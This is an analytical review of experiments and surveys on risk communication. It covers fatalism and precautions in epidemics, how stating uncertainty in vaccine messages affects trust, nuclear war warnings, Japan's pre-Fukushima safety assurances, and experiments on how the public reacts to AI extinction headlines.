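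There appears to be no direct replication of the poster experiment. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2024) reports that 11 of 16 early pandemic findings held up when researchers collected new data, but the 16 did not include the poster experiment.

### When a higher perceived risk increases precautions

A field experiment on HIV offers better support for the model. *Scared Straight or Scared to Death* (Kerwin, 2022) describes a 2012 trial in 70 villages in southern Malawi. In half of the villages, interviewers told people that someone who regularly has unprotected sex with an infected partner has about a 10% chance of catching HIV in a year. Most had thought the risk was far higher. Interviewers reached 1,292 people again one to four months later. On average, the information had slightly increased sexual activity, as one would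 expect when people learn that something is less dangerous. But among the tenth who had originally believed the risk was highest, sexual activity had fallen by nearly half.

In Kerwin's model, past exposures also matter, because people who think each one is very dangerous may conclude that they already have HIV. The more exposures a person cannot avoid or undo, the lower the risk per exposure at which they give up, falling from 63% with one exposure to 22% with four. Consistent with this, the fall in sexual activity was greater among people who had been more sexually active before. Kerwin points out that Akesson and colleagues did not find a correspondingly stronger effect among people with higher initial beliefs. Their estimates for avoiding people at high risk tended to be larger in those groups, but were too imprecise to show whether the effect was stronger.

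*Mortality risk information and health-seeking behavior during an epidemic* (Purcell, Kohler and colleagues, 2024) reports another Malawian trial, which measured vaccination. The participants were aged 45 and over and had been too pessimistic about survival. They thought a healthy person had a 70% chance of living another five years, when the true figure was about 85%. In 2017, interviewers gave some participants accurate figures. Five years later, COVID-19 vaccination was 7.5 percentage points higher in this group than in the control group. This fits the idea that background risk discourages precautions, because people who expect to die soon of something else have less to gain from a vaccine. But the interviewers also described how health programmes had extended lives, and the researchers think that more contact with clinics and more faith in modern medicine explain much of the result.

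Other evidence from the pandemic suggests the opposite. Akesson and colleagues cite a study comparing viewers of two Fox News hosts: Tucker Carlson, who warned about the virus early, and Sean Hannity, who played it down. Hannity's viewers changed their behaviour later and were more likely to catch COVID-19. *Competing Narratives and Belief Cycles* (2023) found that people's belief that precautions work tended to rise and fall with the risk they perceived. The model of fatalism does not include this effect, because in it people work out the value of a precaution from the risk alone.

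*Correcting Misperceptions about Support for Social Distancing to Combat COVID-19* (2025), on a trial in Mozambique, predicts the opposite of a fatalism effect. If people learn that their neighbours support distancing more than they had thought, they should infer from the number of local infections that the virus is more serious than they had believed, and so see more benefit in distancing.

These findings are compatible if the value of a precaution first rises with perceived risk and then falls, as it does in the table for avoiding one contact. Warnings should increase precautions among people who think the danger is slight, as Hannity's viewers probably did, or who can avoid most of their exposure. They should reduce precautions only among people who already think infection is very likely and whose precautions remove only a small part of the risk.

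The model also treats infection as something that either happens or doesn't. For COVID-19, timing mattered too, because people who caught it later might have a vaccine or find more room in hospital. Delay was therefore worthwhile even for someone certain of catching the virus eventually. The optimistic essay in Hayes and Clerk's experiment included the argument that distancing would not eradicate the virus but would allow time for a vaccine. Compared with reading no essay, reading it reduced fatalism (d = 0.22) and increased support for measures against the virus (d = 0.21), although the essay's appeal to togetherness may have contributed.

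## Vaccine messages that reassured, admitted risk or had to be revised

Health officials promoting COVID-19 vaccines could call them safe and effective, or say how effective they were and what side effects they had. Calling a vaccine "safe" is dichotomous framing, which doesn't specify how much risk counts as unsafe. Officials had to speak before researchers knew much about the vaccines, so later evidence was likely to contradict some of their claims. Several research teams therefore measured trust or willingness to be vaccinated when people first heard a claim and again when they learned it was wrong.

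### Vague reassurance and open description

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) compared vague reassurance with open descriptions of a hypothetical vaccine's good or bad features. The preregistered experiments included more than 13,000 people, half Danes and half Americans. The vague messages called the vaccine "sufficiently effective" or its side effects "acceptable". The open negative messages said, for example, that the vaccine was less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine.

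Openly describing a vaccine's negative features made people less willing to take it, but it increased trust in the health authorities and kept conspiracy theories from spreading. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* adds that openly describing neutral and positive features increased support for the vaccine. Vague reassurance lowered vaccine acceptance, weakened trust and encouraged conspiracy theories.

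People who learn that a vaccine is less safe than a flu vaccine have good reason to want it less, so some of the fall in acceptance is a response to worse news. An official with a mediocre vaccine cannot honestly describe it positively, and has to choose between a negative description and a vague one. *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty* (Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, 2024) reviews these experiments and concludes that openness about negative features was barely more damaging to willingness to be vaccinated than vague reassurance.

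Michael Bang Petersen, who led the research, argues that hesitancy caused by openness is "reason-based", so authorities can still address it. Someone who worries about a particular side effect can learn how rare it is, whereas someone who suspects a cover-up may distrust that information too. Petersen also expects openness to preserve the trust that authorities will need for booster doses and the next health crisis. This prediction is plausible, but these experiments did not test it.

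Vaccine-hesitant people often blame official communication. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical about vaccines in general. Of these 265 people, about 91% blamed incomprehensible communication and about 61% felt that key information was missing. However, people don't always know why they hold an opinion, and some may find it easier to blame officials than to admit another reason, such as a fear of needles.

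Officials can also combine a category with a number. In a trial with 8,998 people in the US and UK, *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* found that adding the words "very low risk" to the side-effect figure raised willingness to take the vaccine by 3.0 percentage points. The label helps readers who may not know whether one case in 100,000 is a lot, and they can still check the label against the number.

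### Experiments in which the claim changed

In November 2020, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a new vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). In the confident version, the representative confirmed that the vaccine was 60% effective, would significantly reduce infections and would allow the government to lift restrictions. In the uncertain version, the representative said that the vaccine was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data did not allow a more precise estimate. The representative added that there might be "some things we don't know yet" and that the vaccine would "hopefully" reduce infections.

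Everyone then imagined looking up the research a week later and finding that the most reliable study put the vaccine's effectiveness nearer to 40%.

At first, the two groups reported almost identical trust and willingness to take the vaccine (d = 0.01 for both), although the researchers had expected the uncertain announcement to lower both. After the bad news, trust in the representative fell in both groups, but it fell further among people who had read the confident announcement. About 63% of them now trusted the representative less than the average person in the other group did (d = 0.34). Their willingness to take the vaccine also fell significantly more, but the resulting gap between the groups was smaller (d = 0.20) and not quite significant.

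The range alone probably does not explain the difference, because people who took "between 50% and 70%" literally had also received a wrong forecast when the figure was 40%. Being told that some things were still unknown may have prepared them more than the range did, or the group given the confident message may have resented the broken promise about restrictions. Batteux and colleagues changed all these parts of the message at once, so their experiment cannot separate the effects.

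The speaker may also matter. Participants' average trust in the government's handling of the pandemic was only 2.1 out of 5. Batteux and colleagues suggest that people might see a politician who expresses uncertainty as honest but a doctor who does so as incompetent, because they expect firm answers from doctors.

Stedtnitz and colleagues isolated the effect of uncertainty more carefully. In December 2020 they gave 2,165 UK residents a manufacturer's figures for either the effectiveness of a hypothetical vaccine or its rate of serious side effects. Participants saw a single estimate, the same estimate with a range, or the range with an explanation of why nobody could be more exact. The researchers then told everyone that results from the first few months of real use were at the bad end of the range. For example, the rate of serious side effects was 6 in 10,000 instead of the 2 in 10,000 first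 estimated.

The ranges did not reduce initial willingness to take the vaccine. The only significant negative effect was that people who read the explained range for side effects rated the vaccine 0.16 points less safe on a seven-point scale. That explanation mentioned that some side effects might appear too late for the trials to detect, which may have given people a new worry.

After the update, people who had seen a range for effectiveness were more willing to take the vaccine than people who had seen only the single estimate. They were also more likely to say the vaccine had performed as expected, which supports the idea that the range had prepared them for disappointment. But they did not generally rate the vaccine as more effective.

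For side effects, the gain in willingness was not quite significant. Even among people who saw only the single estimate, 36% said the tripled rate was about what they had expected. Stedtnitz and colleagues suggest that 6 in 10,000 may have seemed as negligible as 2 in 10,000. If the increase did not bother people, a range could hardly have softened their reaction to it.

A claim that a vaccine has no link with a disease is more vulnerable to new evidence than an estimate of effectiveness, because the evidence can reverse it completely. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2024), in *When evidence changes*, tested such a reversal on a convenience sample of 800 people. Participants read a fictitious statement from a public health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link with inflammation of the heart muscle. In one version the authority expressed no uncertainty. In the others it said the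 finding was uncertain and either gave no reason, cited imprecision, or explained that the data did not account for all patients.

Participants then read that new data had revealed a link. Trust in the authority held up better among those who had read about the uncertainty, and explaining the reason for the uncertainty did not seem to do any harm. The statement still offered only two possibilities, a link or no link, so a speaker can make a dichotomous claim and protect trust by saying how certain it is.

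Findings on other kinds of forecast are similar but less consistent. Batteux and colleagues cite an experiment on intelligence forecasts in which people learned that a terrorist attack had taken place and judged forecasters who had expressed uncertainty to be more credible and less to blame. In a financial experiment, people lost trust in forecasters who had ignored uncertainty, but did not withdraw their investments. An experiment on geological forecasts found no evidence that certain and uncertain forecasts lost different amounts of credibility after an unlikely event.

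### When confidence has an immediate benefit

Political scientists Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner (2020) ran five experiments on more than 6,000 American adults in May and June 2020, testing how politicians' rhetoric and media framing affected support for using models of the epidemic. According to *Media Representations of Science during the First Wave of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, they found that playing down uncertainty immediately increased trust in science and support for science-based policy, but risked damaging trust in the longer term if the projections turned out to be wrong.

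Kreps and Kriner also found that people reacted badly to news that the death toll was higher than a previous estimate. But Stedtnitz and colleagues point out that the experiment gave people all the information at once, so it could not show whether they would have reacted better if they had seen a range beforehand.

Kreps and Kriner found that criticism of the models by politicians, especially Democrats, could also reduce trust in science. One possible explanation is that such criticism was more surprising from the party that usually defended scientific advice.

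How much admitting uncertainty reduces trust therefore seems to depend on the wording and subject. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes an experiment in Spain on a hypothetical flu outbreak and its vaccine. Trust in the health ministry was lower when its director expressed uncertainty, even if the director added that nobody has perfect knowledge of health risks. Batteux and colleagues think the statements in that experiment, such as "we are not sure exactly how effective it will be", expressed more extreme uncertainty than the ones they tested. This fits the experiments on COVID-19 statistics, where vague caveats usually did more harm than ranges.

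Warning people that advice may change could reduce the loss of credibility from later corrections. Gretton and Mastroianni, who work for the Canadian government, report that reminders of changes in COVID-19 guidance, such as advice on masks, can make experts seem less credible. Credibility fell less when people had first read that such changes are expected and show scientific progress. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on what happens when an authority expresses uncertainty repeatedly, although most real health crises would require this.

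### What one failed claim does to trust

A listener does not have to be unfair to punish confident sources more severely. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a source is reliable. A reliable source's firm claims come true 95% of the time, while a careless source's firm claims come true only 60% of the time. Then one of the source's firm claims fails. A reliable source would have failed 5% of the time and a careless one 40% of the time, so Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the listener's new confidence that the source is reliable:

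(0.8 × 0.05) ÷ (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40) = 33%

Now suppose the source had said that the outcome was 70% likely. When a reliable source gives that figure, the outcome fails to happen 30% of the time. When a careless source gives it, the outcome fails to happen half the time. After one miss, the listener's confidence is

(0.8 × 0.30) ÷ (0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50) = 71%

The table extends this invented example to a claim that comes true and to two independent claims that both fail.

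| Type of claim | Confidence before | After one success | After one miss | After two misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm claim | 80% | 86% | 33% | 6% |
| "70% likely" | 80% | 85% | 71% | 59% |

In this example, firm claims fail 40% of the time when the source is careless and 5% of the time when it is reliable. That is an eightfold difference, so a failed firm claim is strong evidence that the source is careless. A failed 70% forecast is much weaker evidence, because such forecasts fail 50% of the time from a careless source and 30% from a reliable one, a ratio of only about 1.7. The source also gains very little trust when a firm claim comes true, because the listener already expected that.

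Real losses of trust can be much smaller than the gap between 33% and 71%. In the experiment by Batteux and colleagues, trust in the two groups differed by about a third of a standard deviation after one disappointing study. Participants knew that the announcement was imaginary, and many already distrusted the government. They may also have blamed the scientists or assumed that the new study was wrong.

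The calculation also assumes that listeners understand the 70% forecast as a probability. If a reliable source makes a hundred such forecasts, about 30 will be wrong, compared with five of a hundred firm claims. Listeners who ignore the stated probabilities, as people may do with weather warnings, could therefore trust the more cautious source less.

A source can exploit the same logic by saying "70% likely" when the evidence justifies 99%, since few people will blame it for the rare miss. Its audience will have needless doubts about a well-established claim, and will only discover the problem if someone notices that nearly all its 70% forecasts come true. Excessive caution can therefore protect the source's reputation while leaving the public less well informed.

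### Doubt that the evidence does not justify

A caveat can change people's beliefs about a risk as well as their trust, as it did in the experiment on vaccines and Bell's palsy. A caveat that makes readers doubt a claim brings them closer to the truth if the evidence for the claim is weak, but misleads them if the evidence is strong.

Stedtnitz and colleagues discuss an experiment by Kelp and colleagues (2022) in which a high-uncertainty message reduced acceptance of COVID-19 vaccines, especially among people already reluctant. However, the low-uncertainty message included impressive figures, such as "100% effective" against severe cases, while the high-uncertainty message gave no numbers and said only that "most" vaccinated people had not caught the virus. People may have reacted to the vagueness of the high-uncertainty message or to its less impressive results.

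A more serious case came on 19 November 2025, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) revised its web page on vaccines and autism, which had previously stated that studies showed no link. MON JRNL's *The CDC's New Messaging May Be Damaging Trust in Vaccines, Study Says* (2026) quotes the new version's claim that "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". The revised page also claimed that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. The change was not based on new scientific evidence. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports that the agency made it at the behest of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime opponent of vaccines.

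KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty on Vaccines* (2025) reports that 63% of US adults had heard the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had been proven to cause autism. Most people were already uncertain about the claim, so an official statement could move them in either direction.

Robert Böhm of the University of Vienna and colleagues tested the two wordings in *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (*Science*, April 2026). They assigned 2,989 American adults to read the old statement, the new statement or neither. Participants then rated how much they agreed with claims about vaccines, science and government on a seven-point scale.

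Compared with the control group, people who read the new wording thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to get recommended vaccines and trusted the CDC less. Those who read the old wording thought vaccines were less risky and trusted the CDC more. CIDRAP reports that the new wording had a similar effect across political affiliations. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,000 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of about 0.13. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the wording matters, but the effects may be small, since even small effects can be statistically significant in a sample this large.

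The new wording also made people more likely to agree with arguments that vaccine opponents often use. One was that health authorities should deny a link only after ruling out every connection for every child "with complete certainty". Another was that health authorities and drug companies were working together to hide evidence of serious risks. People may have agreed partly because they believed the CDC's claim that authorities had ignored evidence, and not necessarily because they had become more prone to conspiracy theories in general.

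Trust may also have fallen for opposite reasons in different people. Those who knew that the new statement was false had reason to distrust the CDC for publishing it, while those who believed it had reason to distrust health authorities, including the CDC, for ignoring inconvenient studies. This might help explain why the effect did not depend on party.

### How "not ruled out" differs from an honest range

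No study can completely rule out a very rare side effect. For example, suppose that 30,000 people take a vaccine and none of them has a particular reaction. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be

(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

So researchers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000. With 300,000 people and no cases, the limit would be about 1 in 100,000. The limit falls as researchers collect more data but never reaches zero, so the sentence "studies have not ruled out a side effect" would be true after either study, and even after a study of a billion people.

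Autism also occurs in unvaccinated children, so researchers have to compare how common it is in vaccinated and unvaccinated children instead of looking for zero cases. They can show that any difference must be very small, but not that it is exactly zero.

An honest statement of uncertainty tells readers how large the remaining risk could be and how strong the evidence is. The CDC's new wording did neither. It also accused health authorities of ignoring evidence, which is an allegation of misconduct rather than an expression of uncertainty. The experiment tested the wording as a whole, so it cannot show how much of the damage came from expressing uncertainty.

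In the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), co-author Lau Lilleholt Harpviken explains that stressing uncertainty where scientists broadly agree can create more doubt than the evidence warrants. The researchers do not present their findings as an argument against openness. They recommend stating uncertainty in proportion and in the context of everything scientists know about the subject.

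A fairer test of openness would add a fourth group, which might read: "Large studies have found no link. If vaccines did cause any cases, the number would be below 1 in 5,000 children" (an invented figure). If this version preserved trust and willingness as well as the old statement did, the allegation and the missing context would be the likely causes of the damage. If it lowered willingness too, health authorities would face a conflict between precision and persuasion, even when the evidence strongly supports their position.

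## Nuclear war warnings and claims that nuclear power is safe

Opponents of nuclear weapons have warned that a nuclear war would destroy everything, while governments and power companies have promised that a serious reactor accident could not happen. Researchers have studied the warnings in surveys since the 1980s and more recently in online experiments. The evidence on the promises is mostly historical and comes from Japan before the Fukushima accident of 2011.

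### The Day After

On 20 November 1983 the American television network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the Midwest and its survivors. About 100 million people watched it. *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how both sides of the debate over nuclear weapons expected the film to change opinion. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons, hoped it would win them support. The White House communications director, David Gergen, complained that it would leave many people with "a sense of hopelessness".

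The film was a doom message about what a nuclear war would do, but it did not present the war itself as inevitable. It contradicted the reassurance of Thomas K. Jones, a Defense Department official who had claimed that people could survive in ditches covered with doors and dirt, and that with enough shovels "everyone is going to make it". The film also contained little efficacy information. Fiske (1986) points out in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* that it addressed neither nuclear policy nor whether political action works.

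Fiske reviewed the many studies of the film. After the broadcast, people thought about nuclear war more often, though this faded within several weeks. They became more pessimistic about food, medical care and their own chances of survival, and some became more worried. But more than a dozen reports found no change in their views on nuclear policy. Their trust in how government leaders handled war and peace did not change either.

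Most of this evidence is observational. ABC showed the film to the whole country at once, so researchers could rarely decide who watched. They could compare people before and after the broadcast, or viewers with non-viewers.

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) ran random national telephone surveys before and after *The Day After* on the evening it was broadcast, and reported the results in *Before and after the day after*. With so little time between the surveys, other news is unlikely to have affected the results. Views on weapons and nuclear war stayed the same. The one surprise was a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped President Reagan, whose policies the film's supporters had hoped to discredit. Secretary of State George Shultz may have contributed to this effect by appearing on ABC straight after the film to argue that the government's policy was to prevent such a war.

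In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film was shown and again afterwards. In the second survey, people felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war, thought they were less likely to survive one and had less desire to survive it. Yet they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

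Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak suggest that the publicity around it had its own effect. If so, non-viewers are a poor control group because part of the message reached them too. Other events may also have contributed, such as the Soviet negotiators' walkout from arms control talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast.

Fiske, whose review includes earlier papers by Schofield and Pavelchak, reports that the film had essentially no effect on people's sense of political efficacy, so the evidence that it made people more fatalistic is mixed. If their sense of efficacy did fall, the rise in their intention to act is surprising, because theories of fear and efficacy predict that frightened people who feel powerless will turn away from the threat.

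In *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert (1985) expected such a reaction because the film frightened viewers without offering a clear way to remove the threat. Sixty-three undergraduates filled in questionnaires before and after the film, and 316 students who had not seen it also took part. Viewers became more negative about nuclear weapons. Non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear warfare, a change that is hard to attribute to the film.

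Viewers and non-viewers may also have differed before the film was shown. According to the thesis *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch the film, but watching it had no detectable effect on attitudes or behaviour. Someone who only compared viewers with non-viewers could have concluded that the film made people feel more in control.

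The panic that some commentators had predicted did not happen. Hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986), a telephone survey of parents on the night after the broadcast, found that the film was not very upsetting overall. Political action was also limited. ABC's switchboards received about 1,000 calls, or one for every 100,000 viewers, and people who contacted antinuclear groups mainly wanted information.

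Support for a nuclear freeze had little room to grow, because about 77% of Americans already favored one if the Soviet Union took part. Powell reports in a master's thesis on the period that the public's sense that nuclear war was imminent had been declining since 1982, so a poll that found less fear after the film than a year earlier would not show that the film had reassured anyone.

### Preventing a war and surviving one

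People can be fatalistic about preventing a nuclear war or about surviving one. In the research Fiske reviewed, antinuclear activists typically believed nuclear war was preventable but not survivable, whereas survivalists, who build shelters and store food, believed the opposite. A message that nobody would survive could therefore discourage people from building shelters without weakening their reasons for political action. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of survival as poor in the early 1980s, up from about 40% in the 1950s, yet the nuclear freeze movement still grew.

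Most people did nothing about nuclear war beyond telling pollsters they supported a freeze. Fiske argues that this was not irrational if they were right that one person's activism would make no difference. Similarly, in the pandemic model of Akesson and colleagues, someone who expects to catch the virus anyway can reasonably skip a small precaution.

The Connecticut thesis on responses to nuclear war also includes an experiment that compared three messages about nuclear arms control. One tried to frighten people, another tried to strengthen their belief that they could make a difference, and the third only gave information. In a published account of the research, McClenney reports that men who received the frightening message were less likely to take action than men who received either of the others, while women who received it were more likely to act. McClenney attributes the difference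 to the way men learn to respond to fear. If the pattern is real, an average across both sexes could hide two substantial effects. But a difference between subgroups could be due to chance, so the result needs replication.

In *Understanding Americans’ Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior*, Lytle and Karl (2020) surveyed 2,050 Americans in spring 2018 and 1,479 that summer. On average, respondents put the chance that a nuclear attack would affect them in their lifetime at about 44%, within the range of estimates from the Cold War. Yet when offered eight links to information about nuclear threats and preparedness, only 24% of the first sample and 20% of the second clicked on any.

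These surveys did not use random assignment, so they cannot show whether a preparedness message would help. They do show how easily a questionnaire can mix fatalism with avoidance. Lytle and Karl's apathy scale combined two statements about ignoring the threat with one about survival: "there is not much I could do to save my own life". Someone who follows the news closely may still agree with the survival statement. Advice on where to shelter might change that person's mind, but it would not reach people who avoid the subject altogether.

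### Nuclear winter and support for retaliation

Nuclear winter is a predicted cooling of the Earth after a nuclear war, when soot from burning cities would block sunlight for years and crops would fail. In *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, Ingram (2023) tested whether learning about nuclear winter makes people less willing to support a nuclear strike. The experiment included 1,500 people in the UK and 1,500 in the US. Half the participants in each country answered questions about nuclear winter and then saw two infographics for one minute. The other half skipped both.

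Everyone then read fictional news reports in which Russia explodes three Hiroshima-sized weapons over Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people. They rated five possible responses, from a nuclear strike on Russia to a ceasefire ultimatum. The table gives the share who supported the nuclear strike. Ingram also reported separate results for voters of the two governing parties.

| Participants | No infographics | Infographics | Difference |
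|---|---|---|---|
| UK, everyone | 20.9% | 18.0% | −2.9 points |
| US, everyone | 21.1% | 17.5% | −3.6 points |
| UK, Conservative voters | 33.3% | 22.3% | −11.0 points |
| US, Democratic voters | 24.6% | 15.8% | −8.8 points |

Ingram describes the national results as falls of 13% in the UK and 16% in the US. These are relative falls, which sound larger than 3 or 4 percentage points because only about a fifth of people supported retaliation in the first place. The published counts give slightly larger relative falls, of 14% (from 157 supporters to 135) and 17% (from 158 to 131).

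Ingram states that all these results are statistically significant at the 95% level, but a standard comparison of the counts does not support this for either country alone. Differences at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time in the UK and 8% of the time in the US. For the two countries combined, the fall is 3.3 points (95% confidence interval about 0.4 to 6.1), so there probably was an effect, though it may have been very small.

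The American fall in support for retaliation came entirely from Democrats. Among Democrats, 96 supported retaliation in the group without infographics and 66 in the group with them. Among other people, the numbers were 62 and 65. Democrats may have found the information more persuasive, or the difference between the parties may be partly due to chance. Ingram does not say whether he had planned to analyse the governing parties' voters separately.

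It is also unclear what caused the effect. One infographic showed how many people would die in wars of different sizes, directly from the explosions and later from famine. The direct deaths alone might have caused the effect. Participants in this group had also just estimated how many people a nuclear war would kill, so they had spent longer thinking about it. At the end, Ingram asked everyone how much the risk of killing civilians abroad or causing a global famine had influenced their answers, but does not report the replies. Showing one group only the direct deaths and another group both figures would isolate the effect of learning about nuclear winter.

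Participants were also told that scientists disagree about the scale of nuclear winter. The message therefore presented graded outcomes and acknowledged consensus uncertainty, yet support for retaliation apparently still fell. Everyone who saw the infographics also saw this caveat, so the experiment cannot show whether the caveat reduced their effect.

### Vivid harm and the risk of retaliation

In 2018 the political scientists Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells ran two survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. Their paper *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don’t Understand the Consequences?* (2019) cites a study in which a third of Americans said they would support a nuclear strike on North Korea. Koch and Wells suspected that many people approve of such strikes because they cannot picture the results.

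Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* (2022) summarizes two experiments. One varied information about the human and material damage from nuclear and conventional attacks, and the other about how likely the enemy was to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Both vivid descriptions of the harm and an explicit risk of retaliation reduced support for a strike. Vivid descriptions also increased sympathy for civilian victims and made people less likely to hold them responsible for their government's actions. The summary gives no effect sizes.

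Peace Science Digest uses the findings to challenge the advice that campaigners should avoid frightening descriptions because "people need hope". The experiments support this challenge only when the goal is to persuade people to oppose a nuclear strike. People can reject a strike without making any effort or believing that ordinary people can change policy. A person could finish the survey opposed to nuclear weapons but convinced that protest is useless, and the question about the strike would not measure that second belief.

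Information about deaths can also increase support for nuclear weapons. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which even people opposed to nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as projected US troop deaths rose. Presumably they saw a nuclear strike as a way to avoid those deaths. Whether alarming figures make people more cautious therefore depends on whose deaths the message describes and which choice seems to prevent them.

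### Promises of complete safety in Japan

Before 2011, Japanese power companies and officials encouraged the public to believe that a severe accident could not happen at the country's reactors. Critics later called this belief the "safety myth". The framing was dichotomous because it excluded even a very small risk.

Promising complete safety misled the public and also made it harder for companies to add defences against severe accidents, because local residents could ask why a safe plant needed them. In 2012 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, admitted that it had feared such measures would worry people nearby and strengthen the antinuclear movement.

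Regulators also ruled out some dangers. In a 1990 design guide, they told companies that they did not need to plan for a long loss of all electrical power, because they could expect to restore it. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, far higher than the plant was designed to withstand, but the company asked for further study instead of building defences. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out its power supply, and three reactors melted down. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2015 that Japan had been unprepared because people widely assumed that such an accident was unthinkable.

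This evidence is historical, so it includes no comparison with an otherwise identical country whose companies admitted the risk. Cost also gave TEPCO a reason to delay. But the company's admission is direct evidence that fear of contradicting earlier assurances affected its decisions. Experiments on audiences cannot detect this harm of reassurance.

In a Pew Research Center poll in spring 2012, 80% of Japanese respondents said the government had done a poor job of dealing with the Fukushima crisis, and 70% wanted to reduce the use of nuclear power, up from 44% in the weeks after the accident. The reactors had already melted down before the earlier poll, so people were probably reacting to what they experienced or learned over the following year, including the long evacuations and reports of official failures. These figures don't isolate the effect of the earlier promises of safety, because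 people would have lost confidence after a meltdown whatever officials had told them beforehand.

A graded claim could have survived the accident more easily. Suppose the companies had put the chance of a severe accident at 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year (an invented figure). In a country with 50 reactors, the chance of at least one such accident in 40 years would be

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

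A single accident disproves a claim that accidents are impossible, but it does not discredit an estimate that put the chance of an accident at 18%. The estimate would also have given everyone a reason to prepare. However, the calculation treats accidents as independent, and one tsunami disabled three reactors at once, so a precise figure can give false reassurance too. Some communities might have refused a plant if they had known the risk, which helps explain why companies preferred to promise safety.

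### Safety limits and ranges of risk

Governments also use dichotomous framing when they set a limit for radiation. After the Fukushima accident, Japan at first allowed most foods to contain up to 500 becquerels of radioactive caesium per kilogram (a becquerel is one atomic decay per second). In April 2012 it reduced the limit to 100. Spinach with 300 becquerels per kilogram therefore went from acceptable to unacceptable, although its risk had not changed. Someone who ate 100 kilograms of it in a year would receive about half a millisievert of radiation, roughly a fifth of what the average person receives from natural sources.

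When there is a limit on radioactivity in food, shops know what they may sell, which they couldn't work out from a dose alone. But if the government makes the limit stricter, people who think danger begins at the limit may conclude that the government had been allowing unsafe food. Explaining how the risk rises with the dose could prevent this misunderstanding, but each shopper would then have to decide how much is too much.

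Johnson and Slovic's early experiments tested another part of this contrast by comparing a single estimate of an environmental risk with a range. In three studies published in 1995, each with 180 to 272 people in Eugene, Oregon, participants read invented news stories that presented uncertainty in different ways, including as a range with or without a graph. People's general attitudes to risk seemed to affect their reactions to the hazard more than the presentation did.

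*Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty* (Lee, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people were more likely to mistrust claims of absolute safety than admissions of uncertainty. It also cites interview research suggesting that, where trust is already low, people may take admitted uncertainty as a sign that nobody is accountable. The two findings are compatible, because admitting uncertainty can be more believable than claiming absolute safety and still fail to win back people who distrust the source.

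Johnson and Slovic also found that people considered a risk estimate of one in a million less credible than an estimate of one in a thousand. A power company with a very safe reactor may therefore struggle to convince people even if it replaces "safe" with an accurate number, because the number seems too low to believe.

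## Experiments on messages about extinction from AI

Most experiments on warnings about AI vary the danger described, such as extinction or job losses, rather than how certain the warning sounds. They help show which dangers hold people's attention, but provide little direct evidence on dichotomous and graded framing.

### Extinction headlines and concern about present harms

Some critics worry that warnings about extinction distract the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were British and the rest American.

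The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, about either existential risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the second, they rated how likely the outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be. In the third, they rated all three.

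The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise of 0.31 points was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, compared with no headlines.

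| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of existential headlines | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
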